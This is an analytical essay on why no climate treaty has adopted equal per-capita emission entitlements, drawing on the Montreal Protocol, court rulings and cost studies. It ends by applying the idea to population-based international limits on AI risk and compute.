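In 1987 the parties had promised to help developing countries obtain subsidies, aid and credits for substitutes, without saying how much or who would pay. In London in June 1990 they decided to phase out CFCs completely and to set up a fund, paid for by industrialised countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. The amended text, also in UNEP's *Article 5*, has a second ceiling of 0.2 kilograms per person for another group of chemicals.

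It also ties the duties of developing countries to the help they receive, since their capacity to comply "will depend upon" financial aid and the transfer of technology. A country that cannot comply because either fell short may notify the secretariat, and the other parties cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to decide what to do. This gave poor countries some of the leverage that Agarwal and Narain had wanted, because rich countries that stopped paying could not expect the cuts to continue. But the payments were not based on population. A country with a refrigerator factory to convert could claim more than a country without one, regardless of how many people each had.

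### Why this ceiling was easier to accept

The ceiling placed very little burden on the industrialised countries. The protocol had no fixed world total for governments to divide, so 270,000 tonnes for Maravel did not leave less for Corran, its rich neighbour in the example. Maravel also could not sell the unused part of its ceiling, whereas CSE's climate scheme would have made the United States pay for other countries' unused allowances.

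Developing countries gave up little either, because a refrigerator keeps food just as cold with a different coolant. Coal had no equally cheap replacement in 1997, so a ceiling on carbon dioxide threatened growth in a way that a ceiling on CFCs did not. The CFC ceiling was also temporary. Once every country's limit fell to zero, countries would no longer need a rule for dividing emissions, so neither side had to concede anything about who owns the atmosphere.

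The protocol's later timetables support this explanation. For HCFCs, developing countries measure their cuts from average consumption in 2009 and 2010 and must stop in 2030, apart from a small amount mainly for servicing old equipment. For HFCs, later substitutes that do not destroy ozone but warm the climate strongly, the limits never reach zero. Most developing countries may keep using 20 per cent of their baseline from 2045 onwards. That baseline is their average HFC consumption in 2020 to 2022 plus 65 per cent of their HCFC baseline, and it does not depend on population.

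Governments therefore used a per-person ceiling for chemicals they were abandoning, and limits based on past use (grandfathering) for greenhouse gases they meant to keep using. Convenience may explain part of the change, since countries had by then long reported their consumption, which made past use easy to look up. But the change fits the view that governments accepted population as a basis for allowances mainly where those allowances would soon disappear.

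### How Britain arrived at 80 per cent

Britain's climate target is the clearest case of a government adopting a number derived from equal shares. In its October 2008 *Advice on the long-term (2050) target for reducing UK greenhouse gas emissions*, the Committee on Climate Change, an independent body that advises the government, recommended cutting emissions by at least 80 per cent between 1990 and 2050, instead of the 60 per cent the government had planned. The 60 per cent figure came from the Royal Commission's convergence calculation.

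The Committee on Climate Change called the new target an appropriate British contribution to a deal that would bring world emissions down to between 20 and 24 billion tonnes by 2050. Its reasoning was that Britons should by then emit about as much per person as everyone else. With population forecasts of the time, rounded, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Divide 20 to 24 billion tonnes among about 9.2 billion people. Each gets 2.2 to 2.6 tonnes.
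2. Multiply by about 75 million people in Britain. The country gets 163 to 196 million tonnes.
3. Compare this with British emissions in 1990, which were about 800 million tonnes. The cut is between 76 and 80 per cent.

An 80 per cent cut leaves 160 million tonnes, or a little over two tonnes for each of the 75 million people. The committee's "at least 80 per cent" therefore matches the stricter end of its range for world emissions. If the committee had instead used the roughly 60 million people living in Britain at the time, the same range would have required a cut of 80 to 84 per cent.

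Parliament put the 80 per cent target into the Climate Change Act, as the committee noted in *CCC recommends a minimum 34% cut in GHG emissions by 2020* (2008). The equal share applied only in 2050. For 2020 the committee recommended a 34 per cent cut, rising to 42 per cent after a global deal, which would leave the average Briton with 7 to 8 tonnes, at least three times the 2050 amount. Britain would have kept most of the advantage that a late convergence year gives high emitters.

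The British target does not meet the test for entry into a binding agreement, though population determined its size. Only British law makes it binding, and the Act sets it as a percentage of 1990 emissions, so the number would not change if Britain's population grew faster than expected. Parliament can also change it alone, and in 2019 it replaced the 80 per cent with net zero. The division by population is therefore irrelevant for 2050, much as the 0.3 kilogram figure became irrelevant when CFCs were phased out.

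### Germany's 6.7 billion tonnes

Germany's 2019 climate law required emissions to fall 55 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030 and set yearly emission limits until then. Young Germans and people in Bangladesh and Nepal challenged it before the Federal Constitutional Court. Some of them argued that Germany had to stay within a budget of 3.465 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, calculated from its population.

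The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) used a larger figure, 6.7 billion tonnes. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, a different body from WBGU, had calculated it by taking the world budget for a two-thirds chance of staying below 1.75 °C and giving Germany a share based on its 1.1 per cent of the world's population. The court accepted that a temperature limit can be converted into a world budget and then into national ones. The law allowed about 7 billion tonnes of all greenhouse gases by 2030, of which a little over 6 billion would be carbon dioxide. That would leave less than 1 billion tonnes of the budget, barely enough for another year.

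The court did not hold that Germany was entitled or limited to a share based on population. It noted that other methods of division were conceivable, and that the constitution's article on protecting the environment does not specify a fair share of the burden. But it held that Germany may not choose its share arbitrarily or escape its duty by arguing that nobody can determine the share. Germany has to set its contribution in a way that builds other countries' trust.

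The court refused to use the 6.7 billion tonnes as an exact limit because the figure was uncertain. The UN's scientific panel put the uncertainty in the climate's response alone at 400 billion tonnes either way, almost as much as the whole budget of 420 billion for a two-thirds chance of 1.5 °C. The court therefore let the yearly amounts up to 2030 stand. It struck down the law only because it lacked adequate rules for the years after 2030, which left young people at risk of drastic restrictions later. Parliament had until the end of 2022 to add those rules.

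The court used the population-based budget as evidence of that risk. If Germany had had twice as many people and the same emissions, the advisers' budget would have been 13.4 billion tonnes, with about 7 billion left after 2030. The court could not then have pointed to a nearly empty budget, though it might still have found the law inadequate, since it said Germany's options would shrink whatever the budget's exact size.

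### The judgment against Switzerland

In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (April 2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women who argued that their government's weak climate policy put their health at risk. The court found a breach of the right to respect for private and family life. Switzerland had missed its target of cutting emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, achieving about 11 per cent on average over 2013 to 2020, and had no rules in force for 2025 to 2030. It had also never calculated how much it could still emit.

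The association had done that calculation itself. On equal shares per person from 2020, Switzerland had 0.44 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide left for a two-thirds chance of 1.5 °C, or about 50 tonnes per resident. Under the government's plans, it would use this up by around 2034. The court recorded the estimate and remarked that Swiss policy allowed more emissions than "even" an equal per-capita approach would. The Swiss government argued that there was no established method for calculating a national budget. The court cited the German ruling and did not accept that as an excuse.

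The court required each state to set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify its emissions up to then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method. It did not require the budget to be based on population, and it said each state must define its own path according to its emissions and other circumstances. It also declined to settle the dispute over the studies that the association had cited. Switzerland could therefore comply with the duty to quantify by publishing a budget based on something other than equal shares, provided the budget fitted its climate commitments.

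One judge, in a separate opinion, doubted that a human rights court should go even that far. He pointed out that the court applies the same minimum standard to every member state, while the climate treaties are designed to set different obligations for different countries. He also noted that 21 experts had reviewed one of Switzerland's technical submissions under those treaties, a capacity the court did not have. This is a serious objection to judges choosing a country's share, but it has less force against the majority, who left that choice to Switzerland and objected that it had not made one.

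Campaigners have since interpreted the judgment more broadly. The *Rule 9 submission KlimaSeniorinnen* (2025), filed in the proceedings on Switzerland's compliance with the ruling, argues that the duty calls for a "fair carbon budget" in line with 1.5 °C, and that Switzerland has still not set one. The court's list of requirements does not include the word "fair", although the court says elsewhere in the judgment that states must act on the basis of equity. Legal scholars disagree about how far the ruling determines the size of national emissions cuts.

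### The International Court of Justice

The German and Strasbourg courts each considered one country. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of all states, which made it harder to avoid the question of how obligations are divided among them. The court's July 2025 opinion was unanimous, according to Just Security. It does not bind states, though *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* describes it as an authoritative statement of the law.

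The court ruled that governments do not have complete freedom over the content of their national climate pledges, although the United States and Kuwait had argued that this content is not open to review. Each pledge must represent the country's highest possible ambition, and all the pledges "taken together" must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The standard for judging a pledge depends on factors including the country's past emissions, level of development and national circumstances.

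Population is not on that list, though "national circumstances" could include it. The court quoted the 1992 preamble's remark about low emissions per person in developing countries, but did not derive a formula from it. It treated equity as a guide to interpreting existing duties and said that equity cannot displace the law or go beyond it. A state that wanted a per-capita share would therefore need a treaty granting one.

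This leaves a gap in the duty the court described. If Corran and Maravel together pledge 2,900 million tonnes when the goal allows 2,400 million, their pledges collectively fail. A judge would need some way of dividing the 2,400 million to say which country has to improve its pledge and by how much. The court's factors suggest that Corran should do more, but they do not settle whether it should emit 240 million tonnes or 600 million. Rajamani argues that the opinion strengthened the content, language and precision of the Paris duties, but contrasts this with the position on oversight and review.

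### A limit at home and a claim abroad

A per-capita entitlement under a climate treaty would limit each country's emissions and give it a right to its share. The British target and the court rulings can set only the limit. If Corran's parliament restricted the country to its equal share of 240 million tonnes, Maravel would have no claim to the remaining 2,160 million, no allowances to sell, and no remedy if a later government in Corran repealed the law.

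The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a right that other states had to respect. But that right did not require other states to consume less, whereas a right to a share of a fixed carbon budget would.

The same difference affects the talks on climate finance. Jennifer Bansard, a team leader at the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, reported after the International Court's opinion that some countries use fair-share formulas internally to decide how much to give. Yet contributing countries of all types strongly oppose agreeing on a common formula, because they can revise a share they calculate for themselves without asking anyone.

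## Which explanations fit the record

Contributing countries have an obvious reason to oppose a common formula, since it would fix what they owe. This is one of five explanations for why no climate treaty contains a per-capita entitlement. The explanations overlap, but each implies something different about the cases.

- The states that would have paid could block agreement. If so, population should enter a treaty only where it costs rich countries little.
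- The supporters were divided, and many preferred having no duties to a formula that came with duties. If so, developing countries should have turned down limits even on favourable terms.
- The principle was contestable, so no single formula could win. If so, governments should have disagreed about population even when little money was at stake.
- Consensus among the parties and ratification by the United States Senate ruled it out. If so, population should have done better wherever neither applied.
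- Rich countries had cheaper ways to win participation. If so, they should have offered smaller payments or lighter duties, and other countries should have accepted.

### What equal shares would have cost

Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2007), in *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, estimated what different rules would cost the United States, the European Union, Russia and the developing countries in 2020. They took forecasts of population, income and emissions from the US Department of Energy, and the cost of cutting emissions from POLES, a model of the world energy market. They assumed that countries trade freely, so the cuts happen wherever they are cheapest and the rule only decides who pays:

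cost to a party = cost of its own cuts + price × (its remaining emissions − its allowances)

Lange and colleagues plotted their results as percentages of national income. The table uses their formulas and data to give amounts in billions of dollars a year at 2000 prices, with a minus sign for a gain. It assumes a price of $80 per tonne of carbon, or about $22 per tonne of carbon dioxide, at which the world emits 15 per cent less than forecast. Equal shares then give each person 1.1 tonnes of carbon. Lange and colleagues did not model convergence, so the convergence column applies Meyer's formula to their data, with 2002 as the base year and 2050 as the convergence year.

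| Party | Equal percentage cuts from forecast | Convergence by 2050 | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | 42 | 121 |
| European Union | 10 | 8 | 53 |
| Russia | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| Developing countries | 19 | −20 | −197 |

Under a lenient limit that would have left world emissions a quarter higher than in 2002, equal shares would have cost the United States more than nine times as much as equal percentage cuts, or about 0.7 per cent of its income instead of 0.07. Developing countries would have sold about $227 billion of allowances, over four times all official aid in 2000. At a price of $200 a tonne, with emissions 28 per cent below forecast, equal shares would have cost the United States $284 billion.

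Under convergence, transfers start small. Developing countries would have sold about $51 billion of allowances in 2020, when population had a weight of only 0.375. The German advisory council's estimate for convergence is higher partly because it averages over the century.

These sums fit the view that agreement was blocked by the countries that would have had to pay. The United States, which had the most to lose, objected most strongly to India's amendment at Kyoto. Governments accepted population-based limits where these cost rich countries almost nothing, as with the 1987 ceiling on CFCs. Britain adopted a target derived from equal per-person shares, but the law that set it gave no other country a claim on British money.

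The European Union's row is harder to explain. In 2020 convergence would have cost it slightly less than equal percentage cuts, because its emissions per person were low for a rich region and it was starting from its 2002 share. Lange and colleagues found that it would have gained about $17 billion if developing countries had received just enough allowances to break even and the rest of the world had shared the remainder equally per person. Yet European governments never pressed for either scheme. They may have been concerned about later costs, since the cost of convergence rises every year until the convergence date, or they may have expected the United States to refuse. In either case, Europe's own costs over the next decade did not determine its position.

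### What developing countries wanted instead

In 2004 Lange and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 1,695 people involved in climate policy, whose addresses they had found in UN documents, and received 230 replies. Respondents rated how strongly each party would favour six fairness rules over the next twenty years. Of those who replied, 79.0 per cent expected developing countries to show high or very high support for exempting poor countries from cuts, and 59.5 per cent expected the same for equal shares. Among respondents from developing countries, only 50.6 per cent expected this level of support for equal shares.

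On cost alone, developing countries should have preferred equal shares, worth $197 billion a year on the figures above, to exemption, which only spared them a bill. Lange and colleagues thought these countries might settle for exemption if they accepted that such large transfers were not feasible. Exemption also sets no ceiling on emissions and doesn't depend on foreign governments continuing to pay. The survey is modest evidence, because it measures countries' reputations rather than their governments' instructions and only about one in seven people replied, but it agrees with what the governments did.

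Just before the Kyoto conference, the G-77 and China were still fighting emission budgets, even for rich countries. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the bloc had submitted a paper giving six reasons to reject them and complained that the chairman had left the paper out of his text. A per-capita entitlement is an emission budget sized by population. When the conference discussed voluntary limits, developing countries linked emissions to development, which they called their highest priority. Sixteen years later, the Like-Minded Developing Countries resisted the equity reference framework, which would not have bound them.

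The Montreal Protocol counts against this explanation, because developing countries accepted a per-person ceiling under it and later a complete phase-out. They could accept duties that came late, cost little and brought money. Zimbabwe also asked for a global ceiling at Kyoto, and Ethiopia proposed in 2013 to allocate atmospheric space to every country. India and China were the most reluctant because they expected their emissions to grow fast, and a per-capita bloc had little weight without them.

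It is also hard to know how much of the reluctance came from expecting a refusal. A government that thinks nobody will pay for its unused allowances sees a per-capita formula only as a limit on its emissions. India might have responded differently to a firm American offer, but the United States never made one.

### Rival ideas of fairness

If fairness arguments only decorate national interests, disagreement about them explains little. Lange and colleagues built a bargaining model in which the arguments have some effect. Without them, each party's share of the gains from an agreement depends on its bargaining power. Each fairness rule that somebody promotes then pulls the outcome towards the split it recommends. The outcome settles where this sum is the same for every party:

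(power ÷ share) + total over all rules of [weight × (fair share − share)]

Suppose Corran has 80 per cent of the bargaining power and Maravel 20 per cent, so Corran would get 80 per cent of the gains. Maravel argues for equal shares, which by assumption would give it all the gains. If this argument has a weight of 1, Corran's share falls to about 53 per cent. Corran then argues for grandfathering, which would give it the original 80 per cent. If that argument has the same weight, Corran's share rises to about 60 per cent, so the second argument offsets only part of the first.

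The survey suggests that governments do choose principles this way. Respondents saw the United States as favouring equal percentage cuts and the European Union as favouring a polluter-pays rule. Material self-interest played an important part in the American choice according to 93.5 per cent of respondents, and 86.1 per cent said the same of the developing countries. Respondents were less likely to see self-interest in their own side's position. Among European respondents, 96.8 per cent saw it in the developing countries' position, compared with 75.3 per cent of respondents from those countries. But self-interest does not explain everything, because respondents also thought developing countries supported the ability-to-pay rule, which on these forecasts would cost them $26 billion in 2020, more than equal percentage cuts would.

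The meaning of "equal" is also open to dispute. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) discusses the carbon budget as a kind of bankruptcy, in which countries claim their projected emissions and the claims add up to more than the budget. The most egalitarian of the standard rules gives every claimant the same amount, up to the size of its claim. Applied to the 2,400 million tonnes in the earlier example, it gives Corran and Maravel 1,200 million each. Corran claimed only that much, so it makes no cut, and Maravel makes the whole cut of 600 million. The rule treats the two states as equals, even though Corran has 100 million people and Maravel has 900 million.

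Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose a compromise that first gives each claimant a fixed minimum and then divides the rest in proportion to the remaining claims. With a minimum of 600 million tonnes, Corran gets 1,000 million and Maravel 1,400 million. Each version has a respectable mathematical justification, but none gives Corran close to the 240 million it would get under equal shares per person.

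Kyoto's negotiators also had a rival formula, Brazil's proposal to tie each country's target to its contribution to global warming. The parties sent it to a technical body for study, and the proposal set no targets. The protocol's actual targets followed no shared principle, which shows that governments could make a deal without agreeing on fairness. Governments also adopted the per-person ceiling of 1987 without settling who owns the atmosphere. Disagreement about principles gave every government a reply to the demand for equal shares, but the treaties show that it seldom prevents a deal that governments want for other reasons.

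### Whether population is a guide to need

In *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?* (2009), the law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against allocating permits by population. They argued that any allocation should balance welfare and fairness with what states will accept, and that equal per-capita shares do this poorly. They granted that equal shares would do much more for poor people than an allocation based on existing emissions, but objected that population is a crude way to identify the poor.

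Equal per-capita shares give two countries of 10 million people the same allowances, even if the average income is $2,000 in one and $15,000 in the other. If the poorer country burns coal and the richer one has hydroelectric dams, the poorer one may have to buy allowances from the richer one. A rule meant to relieve poverty should not produce that payment. In an earlier version of the argument, Posner and Sunstein, in *Justice and Climate Change*, recommended directing adaptation aid to poor nations, or to poor people in them. They also warned that insisting on many permits for poor countries could make a treaty impossible, which would hurt the poorest countries most.

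One reply is that people are entitled to equal shares whether or not they are poor, just as a co-owner of a field is entitled to part of the rent. Sinden (2010), another American law professor, wrote that anyone who seriously considers how to divide the atmosphere's capacity justly comes to the "unremarkable conclusion" of equal shares per person. CSE took the same position in 1991, when it asked for payment rather than aid. The reply persuades only people who accept that everyone owns the atmosphere equally. Anyone who supports equal shares as a way to send money to poor countries has to concede that Posner and Sunstein's method would do it better.

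Another reply is that per-capita entitlements are more practical than the alternatives, because governments can look up a population but would have to negotiate a definition of need. The Greenhouse Development Rights framework tried to measure capacity directly, and every setting in its index was open to dispute. Aid depends on donors who can change their minds every year.

After the example of the dams, I think most readers would agree that Posner and Sunstein are right about need. But their warning about feasibility is not specific to population, because a large transfer based on poverty would have met the same opposition. Their own remedy is more feasible mainly because donors could keep it small.

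### Consensus and the American Senate

The conference customarily decided by consensus, so any opponent could hold up a formula. When the European Union proposed at Kyoto that a three-quarters majority should be able to adopt a protocol, Russia replied that important international instruments should not be adopted by vote, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. But a vote would not have bound a country that refused to ratify.

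Ratification is therefore the stronger half of this explanation, but it worked against costly provisions of every kind, so it doesn't explain why population-based ones in particular did badly. The United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, which included a per-person ceiling, but never ratified Kyoto, which had no per-capita formula. The Senate's power made American governments careful about what they signed, as Pershing admitted in Doha, and it shaped the non-binding targets in Paris. Outside the treaties, where neither obstacle applied, the results were mixed. Britain's Parliament adopted a target based on equal shares, while the German and Strasbourg judges used population-based budgets as evidence but declined to impose them.

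### Whether voters would have accepted it

A Senate vote would have been less of an obstacle if the public had wanted the treaty, and recent surveys suggest that much of the public might have. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) asked 40,680 people in 20 countries, and another 8,000 in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, about a worldwide carbon price that funds equal cash payments. Under the design described in Fabre (2023), governments set a yearly cap on world emissions, firms buy permits at auction, and every adult in the world receives the same payment, about $30 to $50 a month.

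The scheme gives money to people instead of allowances to governments, but the net transfers are much the same. If Corran and Maravel auction their 2,400 million tonnes at $50 each, they raise $120 billion, or $120 for each of their billion people. The average Corran resident emits 9 tonnes, pays $450 through higher prices and gets $120 back. That is a loss of $330, exactly what each would have paid when the two countries traded equal shares. (The real scheme counts only adults, so countries with many children would get somewhat less.)

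Three quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported the scheme, even though they understood it would cost them money. *International Attitudes Toward Global Policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes several checks on whether they meant it. In a list experiment, respondents say only how many policies on a list they support, without having to reveal which ones. Comparing responses to lists with and without the scheme showed no sign that people were just giving the respectable answer. Majorities were willing to sign a real petition, and respondents were more likely to prefer a political platform that included the scheme. Fabre and colleagues concluded that public opinion does not keep such policies out of politics.

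Fabre, an economist at a French research centre, raised his own doubts in *Robustness and extent of support for global redistribution*, the plan he registered before a later survey. He suggested that a questionnaire about global problems might put people in a generous mood, and that support might fall if some countries stayed out. The survey covered 12,000 people in eleven high-income countries. *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* reports majority acceptance in every country for nearly all the global policies tested, including ones that would redistribute 5 per cent of world income. It also reports that global inequality was not a salient concern. People who approve of a policy but seldom think about it are unlikely to change their vote over it, while an industry facing higher costs has a strong reason to campaign against it.

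Support also drops when people are asked to give from their own income. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) reports a survey from January and February 2026 in which 73.5 per cent of respondents in rich countries backed giving 0.5 per cent of national income to governments in poor countries. When the question was about 0.5 per cent of their own income, 59.5 per cent agreed. The survey's 0.5 per cent lies between the American costs on the 2020 figures above, which were about 0.24 per cent of national income under convergence and 0.7 per cent under equal shares.

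None of the experiments in these studies reproduces a ratification fight, with months of advertising about what the treaty would cost and who would receive the money. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that their parliament had passed, although earlier polls had shown a majority for it. Public opinion also changes over the years it takes to conclude a treaty. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026), based on an Ipsos poll of over 22,000 people in 31 countries, reports that support for international cooperation fell for several years before recovering in 2026.

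European support could fall twenty points during a campaign and still be a majority. American support starts at about half, and ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate. The seventeen least populous states have less than a tenth of the country's people, and their 34 senators could block a treaty. A global scheme with equal payments might well pass in much of Europe but would probably fail in the United States.

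This suggests that voters, at least in Europe, were not the main reason rich countries blocked per-capita entitlements. In the 2004 survey, 83.9 per cent of respondents thought industry pressure played an important part in the American position on fairness. A later version of that study, *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009), reports that negotiators saw less influence from interest groups than other respondents did. Negotiators may know better, or they may be reluctant to admit such influence.

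### Cheaper ways to bring countries in

Rich countries could get emissions cut abroad without paying for everyone's unused allowances. In Lange and colleagues' data, developing countries could cut 860 million tonnes of carbon in 2020 for about $31 billion. Under equal shares, they would have made the same cuts but received $227 billion for allowances. A government that cares only about the atmosphere, and doesn't think it owes a debt, would rather pay the $31 billion. From CSE's point of view, the other $196 billion is rent for using other people's property, and it is unjust not to pay it.

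Rich countries' offers fit this reasoning. The clean development mechanism paid for individual projects. The Copenhagen Accord set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020, from public and private sources, without giving any country a right to a share of it. Paris let each government choose its own target. Economists also had a way to avoid dividing allowances. Under the harmonised carbon tax that Margalioth and Rudich describe, every country charges the same tax on emissions, which equalises the cost of cutting them. Even now the alternatives under discussion are smaller. *Encouraging findings on public acceptance of global climate policy*, a release about the Fabre study from the German research institute PIK, calls global carbon pricing with redistribution a long-term goal at best. It names climate clubs and partnerships with individual countries as the only concrete plans.

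Rich countries did not always get what they wanted by making cheap offers. Developing countries took part in the clean development mechanism without accepting limits, and the United States left both Kyoto and Paris even though it had helped make each one cheaper. The equity reference framework is also a problem for this explanation, because governments rejected it even though it involved no payments.

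### A ranking

The table rates how well each explanation accounts for six decisions. "Yes" means that the explanation alone would have led an observer to expect the outcome. For the CFC ceiling, the outcome was that governments accepted a population-based rule.

| Decision | Payers could block | Supporters preferred no duties | Cheaper offers existed | No agreed principle | Consensus and the Senate |
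|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 convention | yes | partly | partly | yes | partly |
| CFC ceiling, 1987 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Kyoto, 1997 | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | partly | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| Equity framework, 2013 | partly | yes | no | yes | partly |
| Paris, 2015 | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes |

If "partly" counts as half, the columns score 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3 from left to right. This ranking is a judgement, and the gaps are small enough that changing two or three entries could reverse the order of neighbouring columns. The Copenhagen entry is the most debatable, because rich countries wanted limits on China and India while those two resisted them, so neither side was simply blocking the other.

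The order of the first two columns matters most, but there isn't enough evidence in the record to settle it. The payers' refusal comes first mainly because it also accounts for the CFC ceiling, which gave them nothing to refuse. But rich countries were never presented with a complete per-capita treaty that India and China had promised to ratify, and no one seriously offered India and China such a treaty.

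## What an equal per-capita limit on AI risk would ask of each state

Under a population-based limit on AI risk, governments would first define an AI-caused catastrophe, for example as an event that kills at least a million people, and agree on the highest yearly chance of one that they would accept. Each state would then get a share of that chance in proportion to its population, as it would with equal per-capita shares of emissions. Suppose governments accepted a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year. The United States has about 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so everyone developing or running AI there could together create a risk of up to 4.2 in 100,000 a year. India's limit would be more than four times as high.

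An equal per-capita limit works only if national risks can be added together. This is nearly true of small, independent risks. If two states each create a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe per year, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.99 in 100. But AI risks are probably not independent. Two states racing each other may both skimp on testing, which increases the danger even if neither buys more chips. And if a thief in Maravel steals a model trained in Corran and misuses it, the treaty has to specify which state's limit the risk counts against.

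The moral argument for equal shares is also different for AI. CSE could appeal to carbon sinks that nobody made and to the emissions poor people need to survive, but nobody needs to create a risk of catastrophe to live. A villager in Bihar gains from a right to endanger other people only if her government sells that right or uses it to build something that helps her. Her claim might be better stated as a right to compensation from whoever endangers her, which could lead to similar payments without giving anyone permission to endanger others.

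### Proposals that come close

Nobody appears to have published a plan to divide an AI limit among countries by population, though several proposals contain part of the idea. *CENTRY* (2026) has a "risk budget", but for a single AI system. The budget B is the sum of the maximum risks allowed for the system's datasets, hardware and models:

B = B(D) + B(H) + B(M)

The system is acceptable if its estimated risk is no higher than B. With countries in place of the three components, the formula would describe a population-based limit. Someone would then have to keep estimating each country's risk, which is already hard to do for the components of one product.

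Most treaty drafts limit the computing power (compute) used in each training run, the process that produces a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), bans runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) puts the ban at 10²⁷. By the 2025 draft's estimate, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week for 10²² operations, so a run at the threshold would occupy 1,600 H100s for a week under that draft and 1.6 million under Miotti's. Each threshold is the same for India as for Luxembourg, and it doesn't restrict how many smaller runs a country carries out.

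Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, comes closer, because he caps the total compute for high-stakes training runs in a given period. Developers buy permits that they can trade, and independent evaluations decide how many each one needs:

permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

A developer with good safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5 would need 500 permits for a run of 1,000 compute units, while a careless one with a multiplier of 2 would need 2,000. Christoph suggests that auction revenue could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. But he gives no country a share of the cap, so India would have no claim to the money.

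*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries agree to cap their total production of compute and robots. Companies bid for tradable permits, and the state pays out the revenue as a universal "Citizen's Dividend". Population affects only the payout, and the villager in Bihar would get part of the American revenue only if governments pooled their revenue. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes similar permits to encourage efficiency, not to prevent catastrophe.

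Other writers have considered who should hold AI capacity without using population as the basis. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists redistributing AI development "across and within countries" as one policy option among many. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Belfield's plan for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty, as India's climate envoy had complained, favours the states that acquired nuclear weapons first.

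### Why compute would have to stand in for risk

Governments can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions in tonnes from the fuel it burns. They have no agreed way to measure how much an AI model adds to the chance of a catastrophe, and waiting to see whether one occurs would tell them little. If the chance were at the ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 per cent. If it were ten times that, or 1 in 100, the probability would still be 90 per cent. A state could exceed its limit for decades without a catastrophe occurring.

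Expert opinion is the main alternative. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. Even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts put the probability of catastrophe above 5 per cent for all 24 and above 10 per cent for five. Such judgements help to rank dangers, but a treaty body couldn't use them to decide how many units to count against India's limit. It also can't test a model before anyone has built it. The 2025 treaty's drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they admit that nobody can confidently predict this before training.

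So they limited compute, which they consider the main source of recent advances. Inspectors can also measure it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors could check processing speed, memory and the connections between devices, and notes that only a few companies have enough compute for the most advanced work.

Compute is still a poor measure of danger, and Christoph himself writes that "compute is not harm". Most AI chips are not used by the companies that build the most capable models, as the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) indicates. A chip that recommends videos would use up as much of a country's allotment as one that trains a model for cyberattacks. Two firms with identical chips may take very different precautions. Better methods also let developers do more with less compute. According to Stanford HAI's *AI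 Index Report 2026*, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

A compute limit would also fall first on the owners of data centres. The 272 experts assigned these owners comparatively little responsibility and, for most risks, ranked developers, governments and regulators first. Christoph's multiplier would correct some of this by counting careless developers' compute more heavily, but then someone would have to judge how dangerous each developer is, and compute was supposed to replace that judgment.

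### The calculation for five parties

The example sets the limit at 100 units, equal to the world's present AI computing capacity, so the treaty would freeze the total. The allotments in the table follow UN population projections for 2026. The American and Chinese figures for present use come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which used customs records and data on Chinese production to estimate where AI compute has ended up since 2022. India's figure comes from a Hindi-language explainer by the news outlet ABP Live, which gives no source. The European Union's figure is the upper limit in *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG based on Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data. The chart puts all countries outside the United States, China and the EU at 5 per cent together, so Britain must be well below that, and the table assumes 1 per cent.

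| | Allotment | Present use | Surplus (+) or shortfall (−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2 | 72 | −67.8 |
| China | 17.0 | 10 | +7.0 |
| India | 17.8 | 1.6 | +16.2 |
| European Union | 5.4 | 5 | +0.4 |
| United Kingdom | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| All others | 54.8 | 10.4 | +44.4 |

Without buying allowances, the United States would have to switch off 94 per cent of its capacity, whereas under grandfathering it would keep all 72 units. The European Union and Britain come out roughly even, so a small error in either figure could turn a surplus into a deficit, or the reverse. A small error would not erase India's surplus, because its use would have to be eleven times higher to reach its allotment.

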